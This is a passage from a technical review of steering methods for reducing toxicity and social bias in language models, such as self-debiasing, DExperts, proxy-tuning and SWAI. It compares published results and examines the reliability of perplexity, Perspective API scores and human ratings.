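| Gender | 60.3 → 59.3 | 62.7 → 60.8 | 57.3 → 52.3 | 56.9 → 56.1 |
| Race | 57.0 → 54.3 | 58.9 → 57.3 | 62.3 → 56.7 | 59.7 → 53.3 |
| Religion | 59.7 → 57.3 | 63.3 → 60.5 | 62.9 → 56.2 | 62.9 → 58.1 |

All twelve scores improved. ALBERT and RoBERTa also improved, except that ALBERT's gender score on StereoSet worsened from 59.9 to 61.5. Some gains are tiny, though. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, and GPT-2's improvement there comes from five of them.

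Self-debiasing was the most consistent technique, but not always the strongest. On StereoSet, SentenceDebias brought GPT-2 closer to the ideal score of 50 than self-debiasing did in all three categories, but when applied to gender it also raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5. A model that chose words at random would also score 50, so a technique can appear to remove bias when it has only made the model worse at language.

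Self-debiasing raised GPT-2's perplexity by 6%, to 31.9, the smallest increase of the five. BERT's rose by 23%, from 4.5 to 5.5. StereoSet also measures how often a model prefers either of the two sensible words to the unrelated one. This share fell from 91.0% to 89.1% for GPT-2 and barely changed for BERT.

Yang and colleagues had found far more damage with a test of this kind, in which self-debiasing reduced GPT-2's score from 69% to 49%. The two teams must have set up or scored the test differently, because their unsteered scores of 69% and 91% are so far apart. Their results leave open how much self-debiasing impairs a model's ability to tell which words belong in a sentence.

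The survey doesn't show how well a self-debiased model writes, because the models only ranked or predicted text that people had written. It also left self-debiasing out of two tests, because the method changes neither a model's internal representations nor its parameters. One test checks for bias in those representations, and the other measures performance on language tasks after further training.

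### Reversing the descriptions

If self-debiasing works as intended, its effect should depend on the description's meaning. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) tested this in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad* by replacing Schick and colleagues' six descriptions. One version used opposites, so that "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" became "polite, respectful, or reasonable language". Steering away from politeness should make the text ruder. The second version used random strings of letters, and the third used a single space.

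GPT-2 Large continued about 1,200 of the "challenging" prompts. The table shows the percentage of continuations with an unwanted attribute, averaged over the six Perspective attributes.

| Descriptions | λ = 10 | λ = 50 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Original | 16.2 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Opposite | 18.7 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Nonsense | 20.9 | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| Blank | 22.7 | 20.2 | 19.0 |

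At λ = 100, the opposite descriptions achieved about three quarters of the reduction that the original wording did, and nonsense achieved half. The original wording worked best at every strength, so the description's meaning matters. It matters more when steering is weak. At λ = 10, nonsense achieved only about a fifth of the reduction.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that self-debiasing is inconsistent with its own specification, but they don't explain how random strings can reduce toxicity. The penalty formula may explain this. Any text placed before a prompt shifts the model's probabilities a little, and a token is penalized if any of the six strings makes it more likely. If each string were equally likely to raise or lower a token's probability, independently of the others, only one token in 64 would avoid a penalty.

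The penalty also grows with the absolute rise in probability, so it is largest for the most likely words. Suppose a random string makes two tokens 5% more likely, raising one from 60% to 63% and the other from 2% to 2.1%. At λ = 100, their penalty factors are 0.05 and 0.90. The first token was 30 times as likely as the second and is now less than twice as likely. After a challenging prompt, the most likely next word is often an insult, so weakening the most likely words would reduce toxicity whatever the description meant. This would also explain why the blank did so little, because six identical spaces give the algorithm only one comparison.

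The opposite descriptions did better than nonsense, perhaps because GPT-2 responds more to the subject of a description than to which of two opposites it names. "Polite language" and "rude language" both suggest a text about manners. This explanation would fit Kassner and Schütze's finding that models largely ignored negation.

If this account is right, the method would make even harmless text less fluent, because the likeliest next word usually belongs in the sentence and the method weakens it regardless of meaning. Morabito and colleagues didn't measure fluency or coherence, so their experiment can't show whether this happens. They repeated the test on 1,200 random prompts, but unsteered GPT-2 produced only about three unwanted continuations per attribute, too few for the differences to be meaningful.

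Morabito and colleagues also tried a plain instruction to be "positive, polite, respectful" and so on. With GPT-2 Large, this raised the average rate from 22.2% to 27.3%. Pei and colleagues had seen a similar backfire with an instruction to avoid toxic text, but their instruction mentioned threats and profanity. This one didn't, so priming by unpleasant words can't be the whole reason. The same instruction worked with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, where it lowered the rate from 11.9% to 7.2%, and the opposite instruction raised it to 32.6%. Self-debiasing might also follow its descriptions more closely on such a model, but Morabito and colleagues couldn't check because OpenAI didn't give users access to the full probabilities that the method needs.

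### Asking a model to correct itself

Newer models follow instructions, so one could ask them to remove the bias from their answers. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Self-Debias* with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer questions from six fairness tests and two reasoning tests, then instructed it to revise its answers.

| Model | Average score, first answer | After self-correction |
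|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.3 | 42.8 |

Every average score fell, by between 6.5 and 13.5 points. Scores also fell on questions that weren't about bias. Llama's score on school mathematics dropped from 81.8 to 67.2, although its score on one of the fairness tests rose from 33.5 to 57.8.

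In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues started a model's reasoning with a stereotype and let it continue. In 12% to 33% of cases, the model wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But", as if to object, yet it usually still reached the biased conclusion.

Feng and colleagues' remedy trains the model on pairs of biased and corrected reasoning. Despite its name, it has little in common with the 2021 method. After training, Qwen3-8B averaged 81.7, and self-correction raised the score slightly, to 82.1. The experiment is evidence against simply asking small models to revise their output, though much larger models may respond better.

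### DExperts on models with seven billion parameters

Two comparisons tested DExperts on the same four models: GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit toxic statements about social groups. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt. The Detoxify classifier scored them for toxicity, and LLaMA2-7B measured their perplexity. The tests also included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

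*UniDetox* used the version of DExperts with an anti-expert but no expert, and trained the anti-expert on 25,150 examples of hate speech. The figures in the table come from *Detoxification for LLM*, except those in the second perplexity column. Each cell gives the score without steering, then the score with DExperts.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Output perplexity in *UniDetox* | Dist-3 | MMLU accuracy |
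|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54% → 48% | 17.53 → 18.12 | 17.28 → 18.12 | 0.46 → 0.46 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% → 45% | 7.46 → 10.57 | 8.56 → 9.91 | 0.44 → 0.42 | 40.9% → 37.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% → 60% | 16.67 → 26.71 | 17.30 → 28.19 | 0.45 → 0.40 | 34.1% → 35.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% → 29% | 10.72 → 28.19 | 10.69 → 28.71 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 39.3% → 36.8% |

DExperts reduced toxicity on all four models, but by very different amounts. On GPT-2 XL, both the reduction and the side effects were small. On Falcon, it halved the toxicity probability but raised perplexity by more than 160%. Diversity and MMLU accuracy changed much less than perplexity did. The anti-expert also reduced toxicity on prompts about disabled people, a group missing from its training examples. For Falcon, the toxicity probability on those prompts fell from 56% to 25%.

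Part of the unevenness comes from how *UniDetox* chose the steering strength. For each model, it looked for the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping perplexity no more than 10% above the highest score of its own method. On LLaMA2 this rule allowed a perplexity of up to 9.94, and DExperts scored 9.91. On Falcon it allowed up to 34.8, so DExperts could steer much harder. The OPT result doesn't fit the rule, because the limit there works out to about 18 and DExperts scored 28.19.

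At the same steering strength (α = 1.8), perplexity rose to 69.27 on GPT-2 XL, four times the unsteered figure, but only to 25.92 on OPT-6.7B, 1.5 times the unsteered figure. A strength that is tolerable for one model can make another's text much less fluent, so anyone using DExperts would have to tune the strength again for each new model.

These results are worse than those Liu and colleagues reported, but mainly for a version of DExperts that they had already found to be less fluent. The two newer comparisons also aren't fully independent. They give identical perplexity, diversity and MMLU figures for DExperts on GPT-2 XL, so the later paper may have copied these from the earlier one.

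### Training on steered text

The method that *UniDetox* proposes uses the DExperts idea once, to produce training data. GPT-2 XL writes text while an anti-expert steers it, and other models then train on that text. The justification is a short piece of calculus. Give each text x the score

s(x) = ln P(x) − ln P⁻(x)

where P is the base model's probability for the whole text and P⁻ is the anti-expert's. Let τ be the change in parameters that turned the base model into the anti-expert. If τ is small, then ln P⁻(x) is approximately ln P(x) + τ · ∇ln P(x), and so

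s(x) ≈ −τ · ∇ln P(x)

Training on a text x would move the base model's parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇ln P(x), so a high score means that training on the text moves the model away from the anti-expert. This argument holds only for small changes to the model that wrote the text. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same text helps other models.

The training tested in *Detoxification for LLM* helped both LLaMA2 and Falcon. LLaMA2's toxicity probability was 28% after the training, against 45% with DExperts, and its perplexity was lower than before training. On Falcon the two methods were about level, at 31% after the training and 29% with DExperts. The trained models also wrote less varied text. LLaMA2's score on Dist-3, a measure of variety, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so its low perplexity may not mean better writing.

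Some of the benefit does not come from the anti-expert. As a control, *UniDetox* trained OPT on text that GPT-2 XL had generated without steering. On prompts about disabled people, OPT's toxicity probability fell from 82% to 59%, lower than the 65% achieved with DExperts.

*Detoxification for LLM* got the lowest toxicity by rewriting hate speech into harmless text and training on the result. Toxicity probability was between 13% and 18% on all four models. But perplexity was higher than without steering, and diversity (Dist-3) fell by about half. The models gave shorter and sometimes empty responses to toxic prompts, which probably explains part of both the low toxicity and the low diversity. People did not rate the text in either comparison, so the results are better evidence of the effect on toxicity scores than of the effect on readers.

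### Experts trained on stereotypes

In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) used the full DExperts formula to counter stereotypes. They trained the anti-expert on stereotyped sentences from Reddit and the expert on versions with the stereotype reversed. For gender, each set had 505 sentences, and training took about five minutes. They used experts based on GPT-2 Small to steer GPT-2 Medium, and experts based on Llama 3.2 1B to steer Llama 3.2 3B.

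They tried steering strengths (α) from 0 to 5. Language modelling got worse as α rose, and they settled on 1, half the strength Liu and colleagues used against toxicity. The table gives three measures: StereoSet bias scores; the share of items about race for which the model preferred a sensible word to an unrelated one; and reference perplexity on Wikitext-2. In the anti-expert version, an untuned copy of the small model took the expert's place.

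| Model and method | Gender | Race | Religion | Sensible word preferred | Reference perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unsteered | 65.6 | 61.4 | 62.6 | 92.4% | 19.10 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 63.1 | 50.1 | 46.9 | 90.8% | 20.12 |
| Anti-expert only | 65.4 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 86.3% | 27.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unsteered | 67.3 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 92.2% | 10.36 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 62.4 | 51.4 | 56.1 | 88.3% | 11.03 |
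| Anti-expert only | 62.0 | 48.2 | 55.9 | 73.8% | 15.63 |

With both the expert and the anti-expert, perplexity rose by only 5% for GPT-2 and 6% for Llama. Without the trained expert, it rose by 42% and 51%. This strongly supports the idea that the expert preserves fluency by cancelling what the two sets of training text have in common. It also suggests that *UniDetox* would have found less damage to fluency if it had tested the full method.

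Tong and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Medium directly on the reversed sentences, and the gap in toxicity between texts about men and about women grew from 0.23 to 2.66 on their scale. They suspect that the model picked up Reddit's abusive tone along with the reversed stereotypes. The gap was 0.18 when they used the expert and anti-expert instead, which should largely cancel out the tone.

The evidence for reduced bias is weaker than the stereotype scores alone suggest. Tong and colleagues also measured how much a model's next-word probabilities differ between sentences that are identical except for the group they mention. When they tested Llama for racial bias, this difference nearly tripled, from 10.0 to 28.3, even though the stereotype score moved almost to 50. They ran each experiment only once.

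Their study of single words offers a possible reason. After "The woman works in the hospital, she is a", GPT-2 Small was about ten times as likely to write "nurse" as after the same sentence about a man. Steering lowered the probability of "nurse" for women, as intended, but it also changed the total probability of the medical jobs. Ideally, probability would only have moved from one medical job to another. The expert had learned from sentences like "The woman works as a doctor", and the anti-expert from the same sentence with "nurse". Steering by the difference between them makes "nurse" less likely, even though a woman who works in a hospital may well be a nurse.

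### Tuned models and prompts as experts

Proxy-tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a small fine-tuned model as the expert and the same model before fine-tuning as the anti-expert, instead of models of good and bad text. Adding the difference between their logits to a larger model's logits imitates fine-tuning the larger model directly, which may be impossible because training is too expensive or the model's weights are private.

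For example, suppose fine-tuning raises the small model's probability of beginning an answer with "Sorry" from 1% to 20%. This multiplies the odds of "Sorry" by about 25. If the larger model assigns "Sorry" a probability of 2%, proxy-tuning at α = 1 raises it to about 34%, assuming the proportions among the other words stay the same. The larger model's knowledge comes from its own logits, and the small models contribute only what fine-tuning changed. As in DExperts, the ratio can also carry over the small models' mistakes.

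In *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Trache (2026) replaced the trained experts with prompts. Trache ran Llama 3.1 8B three times on each text: once normally, once after a description of a careful and respectful assistant, and once after a description of a hostile one. Trache then combined the three sets of logits using the DExperts formula. PromptCD also contrasts two prompts in this way.

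Some users mind profanity more than threats or insults, so Trache inferred each person's main sensitivity from their ratings of earlier chatbot answers and chose the two descriptions to suit it. Trache judged success by how closely an answer's Perspective scores matched those of an answer the person had accepted.

At α = 2.2, the average distance to the accepted answer was 12.7% smaller than without steering. A version without the description of a respectful assistant reduced the distance by 9.6% and lowered MMLU accuracy more at high strengths. With both descriptions, accuracy and perplexity each fell by less than 1%. That is a very small side effect for such strong steering, but nobody rated the text, and Trache notes that the low perplexity could partly reflect more generic answers.

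At α = 0.25, however, both versions moved the answers further from the accepted ones, by 8.7% and 15.3%. Trache suggests that the signal was too weak to overcome the model's existing tendencies. But a weak signal should leave the distance roughly unchanged, so this doesn't explain why it grew. The measure is also based on similarity rather than toxicity, so an answer can score badly for being politer than the one the user had accepted.

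Replacing trained experts with prompts avoids the training but requires more computation per token, because all three runs need the full model. The method also has the weakness that Morabito and colleagues found, since it works only if the model responds to the meaning of the descriptions.

### Word counts instead of experts

SWAI needs neither trained experts nor prompts. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, count how often each token appears in labelled examples, such as polite and impolite messages, and turn the counts into a fixed score for each token. In simplified form, the score for politeness is

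ln(odds of the token in polite text) − ln(odds of the token in other text)

divided by an estimate of its own uncertainty. The division keeps rare tokens from getting extreme scores on thin evidence, a precaution that DExperts lacks. While the model writes, SWAI looks only at the most probable next tokens, picks those with the highest scores, and adds the same constant to the logit of each. A constant of 1.5 multiplies a token's odds against an unselected token by about 4.5 and never by more, whereas the ratio in DExperts has no upper limit.

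An and colleagues compared the methods on base versions of two Llama models, with GPT-4o judging whether each text had the intended style.

| Task and model | DExperts: accuracy | DExperts: perplexity | SWAI: accuracy | SWAI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 15.62 | 77.2% | 25.92 |
| Politeness, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.4% | 21.70 | 79.2% | 31.85 |
| Reading level, Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 13.12 | 84.5% | 8.88 |
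| Reading level, Llama 3.2 1B | 15.6% | 14.44 | 71.1% | 12.48 |

For politeness, SWAI was more accurate but had a much higher perplexity, so DExperts preserved fluency better. For reading level, where the models rewrote texts as elementary, intermediate or advanced, SWAI had both higher accuracy and lower perplexity. The reading-level comparison looks unreliable, because DExperts has a precision of exactly one third on both models and its recall is exactly a third of its accuracy. With three reading levels, this pattern arises when every test text has the same target level, which would mean that DExperts was tested on a different task from SWAI. DExperts also relies on a contrast between two kinds of text, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to three.

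SWAI and DExperts performed similarly in a test on toxicity. SWAI had higher accuracy (78.3% against 76.9%), but DExperts had a slightly higher F1, a score that combines precision and recall (0.585 against 0.552). Methods were scored on producing toxic text on request as well as on avoiding it, so the results give little evidence of how well either one detoxifies text.

SWAI gives each token the same score in every context, so context affects its output only through the base model's choice of candidates. If ignoring context were the main reason steering reduces fluency, SWAI should be clearly less fluent than DExperts, whose experts take the whole text as input. The politeness results fit this prediction, but the reading-level results don't. The methods differ in too many other ways for either result to show whether ignoring context is the main cause.

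### Use outside research

All of these tests are research experiments, and none of them documents the use of DExperts or self-debiasing in a commercial product, though a company could use either method without announcing it. Both methods need a model's next-token scores at every step. The developer of a closed model has these scores and could use either method, but its customers usually don't have them. Liu and colleagues could steer GPT-3 Ada only because OpenAI's API returned some of these scores.

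Developers also have to weigh several model runs for every token against further training, which they do only once. With an open model, a small team can do either. Tong and colleagues needed about five minutes to train each small expert and about twenty to fine-tune the base models directly, so the saving in training time is modest at that size. The saving would matter more for a model too large for the team to train.

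## How far the measures of fluency and toxicity can be trusted

Readers in Yang and colleagues' study gave UDDIA and DExperts almost the same marks for fluency, although the two methods had very different perplexities. Perplexity measures how well a scoring model predicted each word, and a word can be hard to predict without being a bad choice.

### Why perplexity penalises a polite surprise

Suppose a prompt ends with "My neighbour is a complete", and the scoring model gives "idiot" a probability of 60% and "gentleman" 0.5%. A 20-token continuation that starts with "gentleman" can read just as well. If the other 19 tokens keep their probabilities, choosing "gentleman" multiplies the perplexity by

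(0.6 / 0.005)^(1/20) = 1.27

By coincidence, this equals the entire 27% rise that Liu and colleagues measured for DExperts on harmless prompts. Most of those prompts needed no such replacement, but one unexpected word per continuation would be enough to produce a rise of that size.

Repetition lowers perplexity. If a model gives five tokens a probability of 4% each, their perplexity is 25. If the text then repeats those five tokens three times, and the model gives each repeated token a probability of 90%, the perplexity of the whole text is 2.4.

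Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested perplexity as a measure of text quality on 2,786 passages from good and featured Wikipedia articles. They damaged the passages by repeating the last few tokens, then measured their perplexity with GPT-2 Large.

| Change to the passage | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 412.0 |
| Last token repeated once | 235.4 |
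| Last 5 tokens repeated once | 50.2 |
| Last 5 tokens repeated 12 times | 8.4 |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 |

The averages overstate the problem for the mildest damage. Repeating the last token once raised the perplexity of 70% of the passages, as it should, and the average probably fell because a few passages had very high perplexity to begin with. But repeating the last ten tokens three times didn't raise the perplexity of any passage.

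Length and punctuation also affected the scores. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. One sentence about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and the next scored 187.9, but the two together scored 60.6. In a differently selected set of passages, deleting the final punctuation mark raised the average score from 169 to 280.

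The DExperts continuations are at most 20 tokens long, which puts them in the unstable range. This shouldn't favour any method in the original comparison, because all of them had the same limit, but it is a problem for comparisons with Zhong and colleagues' longer texts. Repetition can't explain why perplexity rose under DExperts, because repetition lowers perplexity.

### Two perplexities for one method

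Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how well GeDi predicted human-written tweets. At GeDi's default strength of 30, the perplexity was nearly infinite, so they lowered the strength to 0.3. Liu and colleagues instead scored the text that GeDi generated at its recommended settings, and got a perplexity of 60.

Both results can be right, because the steered model gives almost no probability to some words that people write, and so rarely writes them itself.

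The reverse can happen as well. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, proved that a filter on finished texts can change what a model writes drastically and barely affect its score on human writing. Suppose the filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε. After rescaling, the text's new probability is at least ε times the old one, so for a text of n tokens

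increase in ln(perplexity) ≤ −ln(ε) / n

A filter that throws away 99 of every 100 texts about actresses has an ε of 0.01. It raises the perplexity of a 100-token article about an actress by less than 5%, although the filtered model would almost never produce such an article.

Self-debiasing doesn't have this guarantee, because its penalties apply to every token and can add up over a text. Schick and colleagues found a rise of only 0.1 on Wikipedia at λ = 10, but the example still shows why this doesn't establish that the model's own writing changed little. We also can't compare this rise with the one for DExperts, which was measured on generated text.

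Some of the rise in reference perplexity may be intended, because a detoxified model is supposed to assign lower probability to abusive text. When Welbl's team filtered the training data most strictly, perplexity rose by 19% on the least toxic documents and by about 146% on the most toxic. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes Wikitext-2 contains no biased text.

### Similarity to a toxic prompt

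Semantic similarity can be higher for an abusive continuation that drops the subject than for a polite one that stays on it. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, one for the prompt and one for the continuation. In a simplified example, each list has two entries, the first for office life and the second for hostility. A prompt that insults a manager might be (0.6, 0.8). A continuation that is pure abuse, (0, 1), then scores 0.8, while a polite one about the office, (1, 0), scores only 0.6.

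Real lists have hundreds of entries without such neat meanings, but this account fits the results of Tang and colleagues, who found that the link between toxicity and similarity became much weaker after they masked the toxic parts of the prompts. Similarity to a cleaned prompt would be a fairer measure, provided the cleaning keeps the subject. Even then, a continuation that repeated the cleaned prompt would get a perfect score.

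### When Perspective API and people disagree

On the 100 difficult prompts that Schick and colleagues gave to crowdworkers, Perspective API labelled 69% of the unsteered continuations toxic, while only 39% of the human judgements were "toxic". This error grows as the text gets cleaner, so it can distort comparisons between methods, whereas a constant exaggeration would do them little harm.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that a text scoring 0.9 has a 90% chance of being toxic in such a collection, which means that toxic texts get that score nine times as often as harmless ones. The same score would mean only a 50% chance in a collection where one text in ten is toxic, and an 8% chance where one in a hundred is. So as a method removes more of the real toxicity, false alarms make up a larger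 share of the texts that still score high.

Welbl and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They tested three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, separately and in combination: filtering the training data, rejecting outputs that a second classifier flagged as toxic, and PPLM. The strongest combinations reduced toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 44% to 1%. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting, with extra ones from the top of Perspective's scale. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic to be non-toxic.

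The average human ratings still fell along with the average Perspective scores, so Perspective can tell a very toxic model from a fairly clean one, but it is much less useful for ranking two clean ones. DExperts left only about 0.5% of continuations above the toxicity threshold, and many of those could be false alarms, so the differences in toxicity between its small, medium and large experts are too small to interpret.

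Mentions of minority groups cause many of the errors in toxicity scoring. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 after the strictest data filtering, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Hartmann and colleagues recall that in Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A method can therefore improve its score by avoiding any mention of these groups. Liu and colleagues gave this bias as a reason for adding human ratings of toxicity.

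Dialect has a similar effect. The filtered model had a toxicity probability of 22% when prompted with tweets in African American English, and 14% when prompted with tweets in English closer to that of white users. Human raters found very little toxicity in either group and no clear difference between them.

Short samples add another kind of error. Stopping after exactly 20 tokens can cut "assistant" down to "ass", and the classifier may then flag a harmless sentence. Welbl and colleagues removed unfinished sentences and used longer texts for their human ratings. People and the classifier tended to agree more on longer texts.

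### Scores that change after publication

Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with Perspective API in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The toxicity score of a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Many of the prompts no longer rated toxic contained words such as "black" and "white", so the API's update may have corrected some of its bias against mentions of race.

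Updates to the toxicity scorer can also distort comparisons between methods. Yang and colleagues compared their method, UDDIA, with DExperts using toxicity figures from the 2021 DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts together, only months after UDDIA's publication, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. The older methods' scores fell by more, so UDDIA looked worse beside them than it had in the published comparison. On HELM, a public benchmark of 37 models, rescoring the same outputs moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd.

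Perspective API is still running in December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no help with migration. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to score new text on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they recommend only as a fixed reference for historical comparisons. A better way to compare a new method with DExperts is to score both sets of continuations with another classifier, since the DExperts continuations from 2021 are public.

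Researchers already use several replacements. *UniDetox* and *Detoxification for LLM* used Detoxify, an open classifier trained on comments from Jigsaw's three Kaggle competitions. Detoxify doesn't change without notice, but it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and, according to its documentation, treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent. The original DExperts models were trained on data from one of the same competitions, so Detoxify would be a poor independent measure of their toxicity.

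OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind its name can change, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights and take a written policy as part of their input. This lets researchers define toxicity to suit the task, but the results then depend on the policy's wording. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers alongside them. If researchers use a general language model to judge toxicity, Hartmann and colleagues want them to publish its settings and instructions.

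They also criticise studies that train and test a method with the same classifier, and name DExperts as an example. This is wrong about the experts in DExperts, because Liu and colleagues trained them on comments that people had labelled. The criticism does apply to the rival method DAPT, because Liu and colleagues selected its training text with Perspective API.

### Text by and about minority groups

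Fluency can fall much more for some users than an average score shows. Xu and colleagues tested DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering on GPT-2 Medium, using tweets in African American English and equivalent tweets in English closer to that of white users. They also collected harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups.

PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Unsteered GPT-2 had about three times as high a perplexity on African American English as on the white-aligned versions, and at GeDi's strongest setting the ratio was almost 400. Some of the general rise in perplexity may come from training on website comments and testing on tweets, but that doesn't easily explain why the gap between dialects kept growing as GeDi's steering got stronger.

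Crowdworkers also found the text from every method except DAPT less fluent than unsteered GPT-2's. They compared 30-token continuations of 100 prompts, half in each dialect, and gave lower ratings for fluency, topicality and style when the prompt was in African American English. After one such prompt, GeDi produced "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The exact size of the gap between dialects is uncertain because there were only 50 prompts in each.

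Welbl and colleagues found the same kind of gap in how well models predict human text. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well. Filtering the training data made its predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for African American English than for white-aligned English.

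However, their raters saw almost no loss of quality in the generated text. Detoxified models differed from the standard one by at most 1% in comprehensibility, 4% in grammar and 1% in consistency with the prompt. Reference perplexity can therefore rise without readers noticing much difference in ordinary text. These ratings were averages over general web prompts, so they don't contradict the poor results on African American English.

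Neither team tested DExperts or self-debiasing. Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, because annotators often mistake African American English for abuse and many toxic comments are about minorities. They expect other steering methods to have the same problem. DExperts seems likely to have it, since its experts were trained on the same Jigsaw comments. It is not known whether its non-toxic expert cancels some of the bias.

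Self-debiasing uses no labelled comments, so any such bias would have to come from the model's own associations. Welbl and colleagues raise a different concern, that cleaner training data might weaken the knowledge self-debiasing needs. They didn't test this, but a toxicity classifier built on their filtered model's internal representations was slightly less accurate, with an F1 of 0.73 instead of 0.78.

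### How much human ratings can settle

Human ratings avoid most of these problems, but the samples are small and the raters often disagree. In the test by Schick and colleagues, raters gave the same answer about fluency 83.3% of the time. That sounds high until one allows for chance. Fleiss' kappa does this by calculating

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters called 85.2% of the continuations fluent and agreed with each other 83.3% of the time. Random answers given at the same rate would agree 74.8% of the time (0.852² + 0.148²), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.833 − 0.748) / (1 − 0.748), or 0.34. Kappa was also 0.34 for coherence, and the average over all eight questions was 0.42, which the paper describes as moderate. Raters disagreed over wrong punctuation, repeated phrases, and prompts that weren't natural English, such as chat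 logs.

Even with agreement this limited, three judgements of one text give less information than one judgement each of three texts. If kappa is taken as the correlation between raters, the 300 judgements per model give about as much information as 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.34), or 180, independent ones. The fluency result for self-debiasing is then consistent with anything from a loss of almost four percentage points to a gain of eleven. Adding texts would narrow this range faster than adding raters per text.

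Liu and colleagues' definition of "topical" included the word "natural", which overlaps with fluency, so a rater who dislikes a clumsy sentence may mark it down twice. Dinkar and colleagues repeated the fluency comparison with a wider range of people, with the same people at different times, and with a different definition of fluency. They concluded that the original test had too few ratings, that its wording may have been ambiguous, and that it couldn't support truly meaningful comparisons. Their participants were also less willing than the original raters to call two texts equally fluent.

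Raters can miss problems when continuations are only 20 tokens long. A text that goes off topic after 60 tokens may still be on topic after 20, and a repetitive loop may have only just started. These ratings therefore give little information about how either method would affect a full paragraph.

Automatic scores can be hard to reproduce too. In *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, Lorandi and Belz (2024) reran the automatic tests of several steering methods. They didn't always get the original numbers, and some of the differences revealed errors in the earlier work.

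### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Most useful measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text read naturally? | Human ratings of steered and unsteered text for the same prompts | Detecting a small loss takes hundreds of different texts |
| How predictable is the text to an ordinary model? | Output perplexity, with the same scoring model and text length | Good surprises raise it, and loops lower it |
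| Can the steered model still predict human writing? | Reference perplexity, reported separately by dialect and subject | It doesn't test the model's own writing |
| Does the continuation follow from the prompt? | Human ratings of coherence, with the original prompt in view | Short samples hide later drift |
| Has the wording become repetitive? | Dist-n, along with a check for loops within each text | Varied text can still be nonsense |
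| Is the text less toxic? | One fixed classifier for all methods, with human checks of flagged and unflagged text | False alarms dominate when little toxicity is left |
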